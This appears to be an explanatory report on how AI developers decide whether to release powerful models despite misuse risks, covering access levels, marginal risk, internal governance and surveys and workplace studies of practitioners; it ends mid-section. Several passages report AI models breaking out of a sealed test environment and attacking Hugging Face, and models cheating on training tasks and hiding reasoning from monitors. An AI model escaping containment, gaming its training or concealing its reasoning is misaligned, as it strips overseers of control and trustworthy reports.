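# Whether AI developers will release powerful systems despite misuse concerns, and how workplace culture and professional norms shape the choice

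## What a release decision involves and who takes part in it

When a company or research group has trained an AI model, it has to decide who else may use it and on what terms. Release means giving people outside the development team use of the model, whether a few partners or the whole public. Developers often release models expecting some users to do harm with them. Researchers have debated how developers should make this decision since at least 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. How developers actually decide, and how much colleagues, employers and professional habits influence them, is a separate, empirical question.

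Most people who want a model that can imitate a voice from a short recording will use it to translate speech or repair audio, but a few will phone pensioners and pretend to be their grandchildren. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, worked through this case and split the path to harm into three stages. Criminals have to realise that the tool would help them, be able to use it, and make enough money from it to continue. The development team's release decision mainly affects the second stage, because a fraudster who has only a research paper needs an engineer to build the tool, but can use a free website without one.

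### Forms of release and what a developer can undo

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access that a team can choose, from fully closed to fully open. Four positions cover most real decisions, and they differ most in what the developer can withdraw after release.

The most restrictive option is internal use only. Nobody outside the developer can use the model, so this is not strictly a release, and the developer can switch off access at any time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks in 2026. Limited use by staff had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and it wrote better tests during the pause.

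Access for selected partners comes next. The voice team might license its model to a handful of film studios, much as Synthesia, a synthetic video company, worked only with clients it had vetted closely. In June 2026 OpenAI likewise limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of customers, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In September Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release instead of a public one, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer can end a partner's access and knows whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it cannot recover what the partner has already made or learned.

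With hosted access, anyone may use the model, but only through the developer's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes several versions: an app, an interface through which other companies' software can call the model (an API), and an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own purposes. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can keep safeguards there too. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to speak particular phrases, which made it harder to clone someone's voice from a stray recording. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Revocation can be abrupt. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude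 models, took two of them offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Revoking access does not undo earlier misuse, such as a scam call already made with a cloned voice.

Open weights are the loosest of the four. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1, and anyone can download and run them. A check like Lyrebird's then becomes optional, since whoever runs the model can strip it out. The developer can delete the download page but not the copies. (Some developers go further and publish the training data and code as well. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that the risks and benefits depend on exactly which parts a developer makes public.)

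A team can also move along this range over time. In a staged release, it widens access in steps, by model size or by group of users, with a review between steps. It can open up a hosted model later, but it can never reverse that step. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this pattern an "access ratchet". It seems to be the best reason for starting with narrow access, and Seger and colleagues apply it to some highly capable models, which they think developers should not open up, at least at first. Narrow access also has drawbacks. Solaiman stresses the tension between reducing risk and concentrating power, since only the few firms that have a tool profit from it, and few outsiders can check it for faults. Some companies go further and argue for iterative deployment, which means releasing early and often and correcting faults as they emerge in use.

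### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse, such as the grandchild scam, is harm done by people who use a model, on purpose or through improper use. Loss of control is harm done by a model that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy document from May 2026, treats loss of control as a separate category from cyberattacks and weapons, and defines it by the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

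Restricting access helps prevent misuse, since a fraudster who cannot reach the model cannot use it, but it does much less about loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the models then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and carried out more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. No hacker had ordered the attack, and keeping the models in-house did not prevent it.

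Much of what staff at these companies reportedly feared in 2026 was of this second kind. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates and said that many employees no longer believed the newest models could be safely released. The sources mostly cited problems of control, with models cheating on their training tasks to score higher or hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, which makes more sense as a response to a model nobody can contain than as a response to fraud. So an employee who opposes a release in 2026 may have no strong view about misuse.

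Company announcements also blur misuse and misalignment. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* covers OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. "Safety" in a headline like that can mean either problem or both. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's own account of its procedures, published that November, is more precise. It discusses containing models for research and lists misuse and misalignment separately for external deployment.

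The two risks overlap in that the same ability can contribute to both. A model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to a criminal and also harder to contain.

### Dual use and marginal risk

Breaking into computers is also the standard example of dual use, which means that a technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to get in. In 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at this. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had in effect told Washington that the company had created "a cyber weapon". Yet O'Brien reported that when the government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 in June, cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got it first. The release restricted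 who could use the model rather than removing the dangerous ability, because the same ability made the model useful.

Dual use alone is little help in deciding whether to release a system, since even kitchen knives are dual-use. A developer also needs to know the marginal risk, which is the harm a release would add beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. A new voice-cloning program adds little risk if convincing ones are already free online, but a lot if the available ones still sound robotic.

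Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure for models with open weights. An assessor names the threat, then works out how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models. The assessor then looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and writes down the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for fake intimate images of real people, against which they saw no easy defence. Their judgment about software flaws was based on the open models of early 2024, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an open model with the abilities of Mythos.

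How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. In its tiers for chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI's governance framework compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. A developer who says "it's already out there" is instead comparing the model with what exists today. Under that baseline, each release becomes part of the comparison for the next one, and a long series of small additions can pass without anyone having approved the total. But a developer deciding this week can only affect what happens from this week on, and a 2021 baseline counts harm against the developer that would occur anyway. Both comparisons are legitimate, because the 2021 baseline measures the accumulated change and today's measures what one release adds.

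That argument also needs measurements to support it, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Who has a say

In a university group, the people who built a model usually decide whether to release it. For example, Ovadya and Whittlestone report that the researchers behind Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions on video in real time, chose not to share their code. In a frontier company, which trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, many more people take part, and some have much more power over the decision than others.

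Researchers and engineers test the model and tend to know its weaknesses first. They can raise an alarm, refuse a task or resign. OpenAI's governance framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident. Product managers plan the launch, including its date, features and first customers. They can add a safeguard or push the date back, and for an everyday harm like phone fraud, their choices may matter more than any formal review. OpenAI's framework mainly covers severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The officers who may propose changes to its rules include the heads of safety, security, compliance and legal affairs, but no product managers.

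Safety staff test models and advise on their release. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, whose duties included modelling threats, running capability tests and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, sits above this post. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group has no veto, since the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leadership to approve or reject its recommendations.

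Executives also decide which teams the advisers belong to. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had handed responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. TNW noted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team and said the research leaders for those areas all reported to its head of safety.

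A board can overrule executives if it has the power and the information. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI, reported the testimony and called it encouraging, but correctly notes that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. The coalition adds that the members are part-time and that it sees no public sign they have their own oversight staff.

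Since 2026 governments have had a say too. OpenAI narrowed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol because the Trump administration asked it to.

### Belief, stated intention and conduct

The GPT-5.6 Sol case shows how easily observers can misread a company's attitude to misuse if they look only at its decision to restrict a model. OpenAI appeared cautious because it limited a powerful model to a few approved customers. But it said at the time that it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default, and that it expected wider availability within weeks.

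Mills's report includes beliefs, stated intentions and conduct, which can differ from one another. The employees' view that the newest models cannot be safely released is a belief, and most of those who hold it can only object or leave. An Anthropic spokesperson stated an intention, that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but the word "may" means this is not a commitment. The spokesperson also pointed to the company's conduct, saying it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. A week later, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the delay to the company's latest model was six weeks or more. That is a real sacrifice, but a delay in training does not show what Anthropic will do when the model is finished and a competitor has just launched one.

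Each kind of evidence about developers covers only part of a release decision. Surveys record beliefs and stated intentions, usually from people who will never make the final decision. Release records show what developers did, but their motives have to be guessed. Workplace studies, insider testimony and open letters fall somewhere between the two, and each is biased in a different way by who speaks up, so it is safer to weigh each kind of evidence separately than to pool them.

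## Surveys of AI researchers and technology employees

Several research teams have surveyed AI researchers about misuse, publication and the speed of development, and the company behind a workplace app has polled staff at large technology firms. In the largest of these surveys, about three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so few of them will ever decide whether to release a frontier model. Their opinions are still relevant to that decision because companies hire from the same profession and new staff bring its habits with them.

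### Review before publication

In 2019, the year of OpenAI's GPT-2 decision, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the survey that deals most directly with release. They invited 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 524 took part. Of these, 59% supported pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of possible harms before a team makes its research or model public.

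Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers must always share. 84% said a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% said the trained model. The difference could reflect concern about misuse, since a trained model helps a fraudster far more than a description does. It could also reflect other concerns, such as the cost of training a model that a rival could then use for free. The other 78% do not necessarily favour withholding models, since someone who denies that researchers must always share a model may still think they usually should.

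On these questions, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between researchers in academia and those in industry. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies employ people with laxer views, because even if the 524 respondents had been split evenly between the two groups, a gap of less than about eight percentage points would have been indistinguishable from chance.

Only 17% of the researchers invited took part, and the views of the other 2,506 are unknown. About 309 respondents supported pre-publication review, so support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10%, if all the nonrespondents opposed it, to 93%, if they all favoured it. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the nonrespondents, usually that they resemble the people who answered. Authors often leave this assumption unstated.

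Neither extreme is plausible, so it helps to calculate how much non-respondents would have to differ from respondents to change the result. Support for review would fall below half of everyone invited if it were about 48% or lower among non-respondents, 11 points below the figure for respondents. That could easily happen if people who care about ethics are more willing to answer a survey about it. For sharing methods, the same calculation gives a threshold of 43%, which is 41 points below the respondents' 84%, and a gap that wide is much less plausible. The near-consensus on sharing methods is therefore fairly secure, but the majority for review might disappear with a higher response rate.

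In a smaller 2023 poll, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, asked 92 specialists about 50 statements on what AGI labs should do, including risk assessment before deployment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people at most tasks.) GovAI's *New Survey* reports 51 responses, a rate of 55%, and broad consensus for many of the practices. Because more than half responded, any statement that all the respondents agree with has the support of most of the people invited. But GovAI chose the 92 as leading experts in AGI safety and governance, and people who work on safeguards for a living can be expected to favour them. So although the poll is a good guide to what specialists advise, it is a poor guide to what an engineer with a launch date would accept.

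Researchers support openness as well as caution. In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". This doesn't necessarily contradict the 22% of 2019, because the 2019 question was about what researchers must share every time, while the 2024 question was about what would be desirable in general. The 2024 survey also left "open-source" undefined, so some respondents may have had published weights in mind and others only code. A majority in the same survey thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Some may have supported open models because they opposed a few companies controlling the field, without thinking much about misuse.

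### How much misuse worries them

The UCL team collected the email addresses of people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, emailed a random sample of 99,516, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 54% saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw the two as roughly equal. The team emphasises the combined 87%. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

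The most informative question for this report was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories by hand. Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, came first with 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause irreversible catastrophe, accounted for 3.4%, and alignment and control for another 4.0%.

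Misuse was the most common answer, but about four in five respondents wrote about something else. Many answers are too general to reveal an attitude to release. One respondent in the misuse category wrote that AI is "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", but someone who believes that could still publish every model they train. The low figure for existential risk may be out of date, since the survey closed in July 2024, before the first reasoning models and two years before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

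Far more respondents express concern when a survey gives them a list of worries. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, including one in which AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 73% thought this scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86% thought the same of the spread of false information. The two surveys are compatible, since a respondent can consider engineered viruses a serious concern and still name unemployment as their biggest worry. Probably the open question better indicates what researchers would raise themselves in a meeting about a release, while the list better indicates what they would concede if a colleague raised it.

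Many AI researchers are both worried and enthusiastic about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who grouped people by how they perceived risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, 48% of the researchers who thought very advanced AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. People with such views can release a model even though they expect some users to do harm with it, and see no contradiction in doing so.

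There is little evidence on what researchers do about misuse concerns in their own work. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on language technology about dual use. They defined the term more narrowly than most, as the malicious reuse of research that its makers developed without harmful intent. They advertised an online form on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who began it, 48 finished.

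Among those 48, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but 46% thought about it often or always. When Kaffee and colleagues asked what people did to prevent misuse of their work, 31.8% said they did nothing, the most common answer. Another 22.7% said they tried to choose tasks that were hard to misuse, but didn't explain how they judged this. Others wrote ethics statements or limited access to what they had made. The figures of 31.8% and 22.7% would match 14 and 10 people out of 44, so a few different volunteers could have changed the order of the answers. People with no interest in dual use had little reason to fill in the form, which suggests that inaction is more common in the field than among these respondents.

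The survey's respondents mostly considered misuse when planning a project or writing the paper, and less after submitting or publishing it. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often easier to identify once the software or model exists, so a team that discusses misuse only at the start does so before it knows what the finished system will be like. Employers did not seem to make up for this, since only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about their institution's support.

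These habits contrast with the ethical views that researchers in the same field report. In another 2022 survey of language researchers, by Michael and colleagues, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build easily misusable systems. But the sample was 327 people from a target population of 6,323, and respondents could take "easily misusable" to describe other people's systems and not their own.

### Responsibility and speed

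Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because scientists have often passed that responsibility to users. The survey's written answers look closer to that traditional view. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are all problems with how people use the technology after it leaves the lab. The team sees some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses.

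The two findings may be easier to reconcile than they look. Most respondents worked in universities, and a university researcher who reads "the people who create AI systems" may well think of OpenAI or Google. Respondents who read it that way were holding someone else responsible when they agreed with the statement. Asking respondents about responsibility for their own models would have settled this. UCL's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first full report on the survey, found that the public and researchers disagree about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI.

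Many researchers also doubt that outsiders understand the risks. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future AI stem from misunderstandings of the research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the UCL survey, respondents from firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much, while similar shares in every sector thought computer scientists were best placed to understand the risks. Anyone who believes that has a reason to prefer review by colleagues to outside restrictions. However, when the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts, they wanted more regulation, as the public did.

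Two surveys that asked different questions about the speed of AI development seem to show researchers leaning in opposite directions. The UCL team asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", and 40% disagreed while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Some nine months earlier, AI Impacts had asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Slightly more chose a faster rate (39%) than a slower one (35%), and 27% chose the current rate.

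The wording of the questions probably explains the difference between the two surveys. A researcher who wants somewhat faster progress has to reject "as quickly as possible" in the UCL survey, and so is counted among the apparent sceptics. The UCL item also didn't let respondents say that the present pace was about right. The AI Impacts question measures preferences better, but respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. A developer deciding whether to delay its own release usually has to assume that the delay won't slow other projects equally.

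Of the UCL respondents, 51% thought AGI was inevitable, and they were significantly more likely than the others to want development to go as fast as possible. They were also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable). The survey cannot show whether believing AGI is inevitable makes people want faster development, or whether people who want faster development believe AGI is inevitable because it is convenient to do so.

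### What people say they would do

Most surveys ask only for opinions, but Zhang and colleagues also asked what respondents would do about military work they opposed. For lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign. This group made up 42% of those who opposed such work, which implies that about three quarters of the sample opposed it.

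Only 42% of the opponents said they would risk their jobs, even though the survey was anonymous and answering carried no risk. But if anything like 31% of a research team did threaten to leave, few employers could ignore it, particularly in a field where skilled people are scarce. There are reasons to expect fewer such threats over a model release. A weapon is built to do harm, whereas a general-purpose model is mostly used for good or trivial things and abused by a minority of users, so the objector has a weaker case and a less obvious moment to make it.

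Blind, an anonymous chat app whose users must verify a work email address, asked technology employees two questions between 10 and 17 July 2019 and received 3,826 responses. FedScoop's *Many workers at AI companies have reservations about law enforcement use* reports that slightly more than half of respondents at Microsoft, Google and Amazon were willing to create AI software for law enforcement. About seven in ten at the same companies said they worried about misuse of AI. Willingness was highest at Microsoft (58.7%) and lowest at Apple (about 37%).

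AIwire's *Cloud Developers Ambivalent on AI Misuse* (2019) called the combination of willingness and worry paradoxical. The press accounts do not report how many people held both views, but if half are willing and 70% are worried, then between 20% and 50% of respondents must be both. The two views need not conflict. An engineer may think that police have legitimate uses for face recognition and also fear what a stalker would do with the same program. Another may dislike the work but be willing to do it because they expect the company to assign it to someone else if they refuse. Blind asked only two questions, so its survey could not distinguish between these engineers.

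It is also unclear exactly what Blind asked and whom it reached. AIwire describes the question about worry as one about facial recognition, while FedAgent's *Tech Company Employees Express Concerns Over Law Enforcement AI* and FedScoop describe it as a question about AI in general. AIwire calls the respondents developers, but a work email address doesn't show what job someone does. Futurism noted that nobody knew what jobs the respondents to another Blind poll did, and that their number ranged from 57 at Tesla to 857 at Amazon. The 2019 poll is therefore good evidence that many technology workers fear misuse and would still build a controversial product, but its exact percentages and ranking of companies are much less reliable.

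### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The AI Impacts survey gives the best evidence of how much the form of a question affects the answers. Katja Grace and colleagues gave different versions of the same question to random groups of their 2,778 respondents, so any difference in answers beyond chance must come from the version.

Some of the differences were large. One group was asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and typically answered 17 years away. Another group estimated the probability for fixed dates, which produced a forecast of 34 years. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast was 2047 for all tasks, but 2116 for the automation of all occupations. Doing every task would seem to include doing every job, and they say they do not know what explains the gap.

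Answers about catastrophe varied less with the wording of the question. Respondents received one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The first asked about future AI advances in general, and 47% put the chance at 10% or more. The second specified that the cause would be a failure to control AI, and 51% did. The third limited the question to the next hundred years, and 41% did. A specific event cannot be more probable than the general one that contains it, so the second figure should not be higher than the first, but a four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance.

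Survey answers may depend on the questionnaire as a whole. Grace and colleagues note that the median respondent gave a 2% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome in the 2019 survey by Zhang's team, and 5% in each of the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Both teams recruited from the same leading conferences. But Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions and changed the definition of the machines they asked about, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the data directly.

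Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes objections to the survey's questions and funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it might happen. Other critics pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to such risks.

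Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair for the question on the long-run impact of such machines, which assumes they will exist. It applies less to the general extinction question, which refers only to "future AI advances" and produced a similar result. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. A researcher with no particular mechanism in mind may write 5% because it looks like a modest number, and Scientific American also quotes Dietterich as doubting that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. Grace replies that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk real, and that at least one survey should cover this. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that funding for this kind of work was easy to find, which left little reason to please anyone. The questions are public, so readers can check them for slant without guessing at motives.

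O'Donovan and colleagues also criticize asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. As a corrective, they offer the 3% who named existential risk in response to their own open question. But this cannot refute the AI Impacts result, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still write "fake news" when asked for only one worry. The 3% is therefore not the share of researchers who take extinction seriously, and the 47% figure does not mean that half the field is preoccupied with it.

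Loaded wording can also inflate support for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 77% preferred designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to the direct pursuit of AGI. The word "acceptable" favors the first option, since few people would prefer an unacceptable profile. A question that mentioned what a company might lose by waiting would have been closer to the choice developers face, and fewer people would probably have chosen the careful option.

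### Who answers, and who never gets asked

The dispute is also about sampling. When Grace presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on an online forum, a commenter objected that only 15% of those invited had answered, and that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey.

AI Impacts has a good reply to part of this. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it paid participants, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. More tellingly, it looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so AI safety enthusiasts cannot have produced that median by responding in large numbers. This reply does not cover people like Dietterich, who left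 because of the questions. AI Impacts says that around 15% of people who see any questions leave without answering, but it cannot know what they would have said.

The two groups also disagree about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses the UCL team analysed, and compares it with 15% for its own survey. The 4% figure is the right one for judging the results, but the calculation that gave a range of 10% to 93% for pre-publication review shows that neither rate guarantees much.

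| Survey | Invited | Share analysed | Finding among respondents | Possible range among all invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 3,030 | 17% | 59% support pre-publication review | 10% to 93% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | about 20,000 | 15% | 73% see dangerous groups' use of AI as a substantial or extreme concern | 11% to 96% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4% | 87% think benefits outweigh or balance risks | 4% to 99% |

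The row for Grace and colleagues treats the 1,345 people who received that question as typical of all respondents, which is reasonable because the team picked them at random. Their paper gives 2,652 invitations for the Zhang survey rather than 3,030, which would raise that survey's response rate to about 20% and hardly change the range. The UCL survey has the widest range despite having by far the most respondents, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the uncertainty about people who didn't respond.

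Even if everyone invited had responded, the surveys would represent only the people on the invitation list. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she does most requests from strangers, and suspected that busy senior people were missing while junior ones were keen to be heard. The UCL questionnaire was available only in English, and 8% of those who gave a country worked in China, where companies such as DeepSeek publish some of the most capable open-weight models.

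The largest gap concerns the staff of frontier companies. Researchers get onto these survey lists by publishing papers, but much of the work on frontier models never becomes a paper. GovAI's survey included experts from AGI labs, but only a few dozen people answered in total. Surveys of product teams cover everyday practice more than views on release, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders with concerns, has so far only planned its survey of frontier company staff. O'Donovan and colleagues expect access to get harder as companies take over more of the research, because the companies' interests are likely to encourage secrecy.

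## Studies of practitioners at work

A survey can show that an engineer worries about misuse, but researchers have to ask about particular projects or sit in on meetings to find out what happened after the engineer mentioned the worry to a colleague. Observation also catches behaviour that people would be unlikely to report. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed data scientists at a technology company whose governance team had written detailed templates for assessing risk. One data scientist could truthfully have said in a questionnaire that she used the template, but she skipped the sections on fairness and validation and dealt only with data sources, which she needed for her immediate task.

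Interview studies usually reach a few dozen people at most, all of them willing to talk. Observers see only the meetings that a company opens to them. Nahar and colleagues did not have permission to record, so they worked from notes. Studies of this kind are good at showing how a concern gets lost, but they are a poor way to estimate how often it happens.

### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's usual term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do their ordinary work, and only two ran controlled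 experiments. Most of this literature therefore consists of what people say about their jobs, and researchers can rarely use it to separate the effect of a tight deadline from the other effects of working at a company that sets tight deadlines.

Deng and colleagues found that in studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies, including people with no formal responsibility for these issues, were more often aware of them. Many had first learned of them through a regulation or a new company policy.

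Support from employers has grown more slowly. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than building and launching products. The teams responsible are short of staff, have to fit into product teams' timetables, and meet resistance from leadership when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch. Startups do worse than large firms. The figure counts papers, not companies, and specialists in almost any field will tell interviewers they have too few people and too little time. The persistence of the complaint after companies created formal roles and procedures for the work is more telling.

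Practitioners told researchers that they could win support from their leadership by making the work less laborious, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, or complying with regulation. In two of the studies, for example, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Customers are less likely to demand work on preventing misuse, because the victims, such as a pensioner who gets a call from a cloned voice, are often not customers of the company that made the software.

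### Noticing the problem

A hypothetical case shows where a concern about misuse can go unaddressed. Suppose a company of 200 people sells software that uses another organisation's voice model to read a manuscript aloud in its author's voice. Four weeks before launch, an engineer finds that the software can copy anyone's voice from a 30-second recording, including a stranger's voicemail greeting. The company could prevent much of this copying by making each customer read out a random sentence first, but building that check would take three weeks.

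An engineer first has to see a misuse concern as a problem that the company's rules cover. Nahar and colleagues spent roughly 22 hours observing at their partner company in 2023. They distinguish "champions", who are already motivated to push for responsible AI, from the non-champions who make up most of the staff. In the project meetings that the governance team was invited to, responsible AI came up once, in passing, and everyone treated it as a low risk compared with client deadlines. One team completed its risk templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none.

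Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led these data scientists to equate responsible AI with race and gender, so that a project involving neither seemed exempt. This is a conjecture from a single company, but it would explain why a conscientious engineer who thinks a form is about bias might leave it blank even when the product can imitate a stranger.

They then tested a remedy on 29 practitioners, mostly non-champions, who each filled in a risk assessment for a system of their own. Some saw ordinary stories of AI harm, while others saw stories designed to be surprising, severe and specific to their system. The second group spent about ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories. This suggests that some of the indifference comes from not picturing the harm, and that a company could reduce it fairly cheaply. But the experiment measured attention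 during an exercise, and nobody had to delay a product because of what they found.

A person's role also affects what they know to look for. For *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024, including managers, developers, testers and security staff. Product managers and requirements analysts, who specify what a system must do, generally reported more familiarity with ethical principles for AI. Testers and security or privacy specialists generally reported less, except on data protection. The security specialists concentrated on traditional measures such as encryption and access control.

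This result is a concern for preventing misuse, since testers and security staff seem the most likely to discover that the software accepts a stranger's voicemail. The evidence is only moderately strong, though. Baldwin and colleagues recruited through online forums and a paid survey platform, which let them select people by industry but not by role. They also relied on self-reports, and a tester who can't name any ethical principles may still be very good at anticipating what a fraudster would do.

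### Whose job it is

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that people outside their own team should prevent it.

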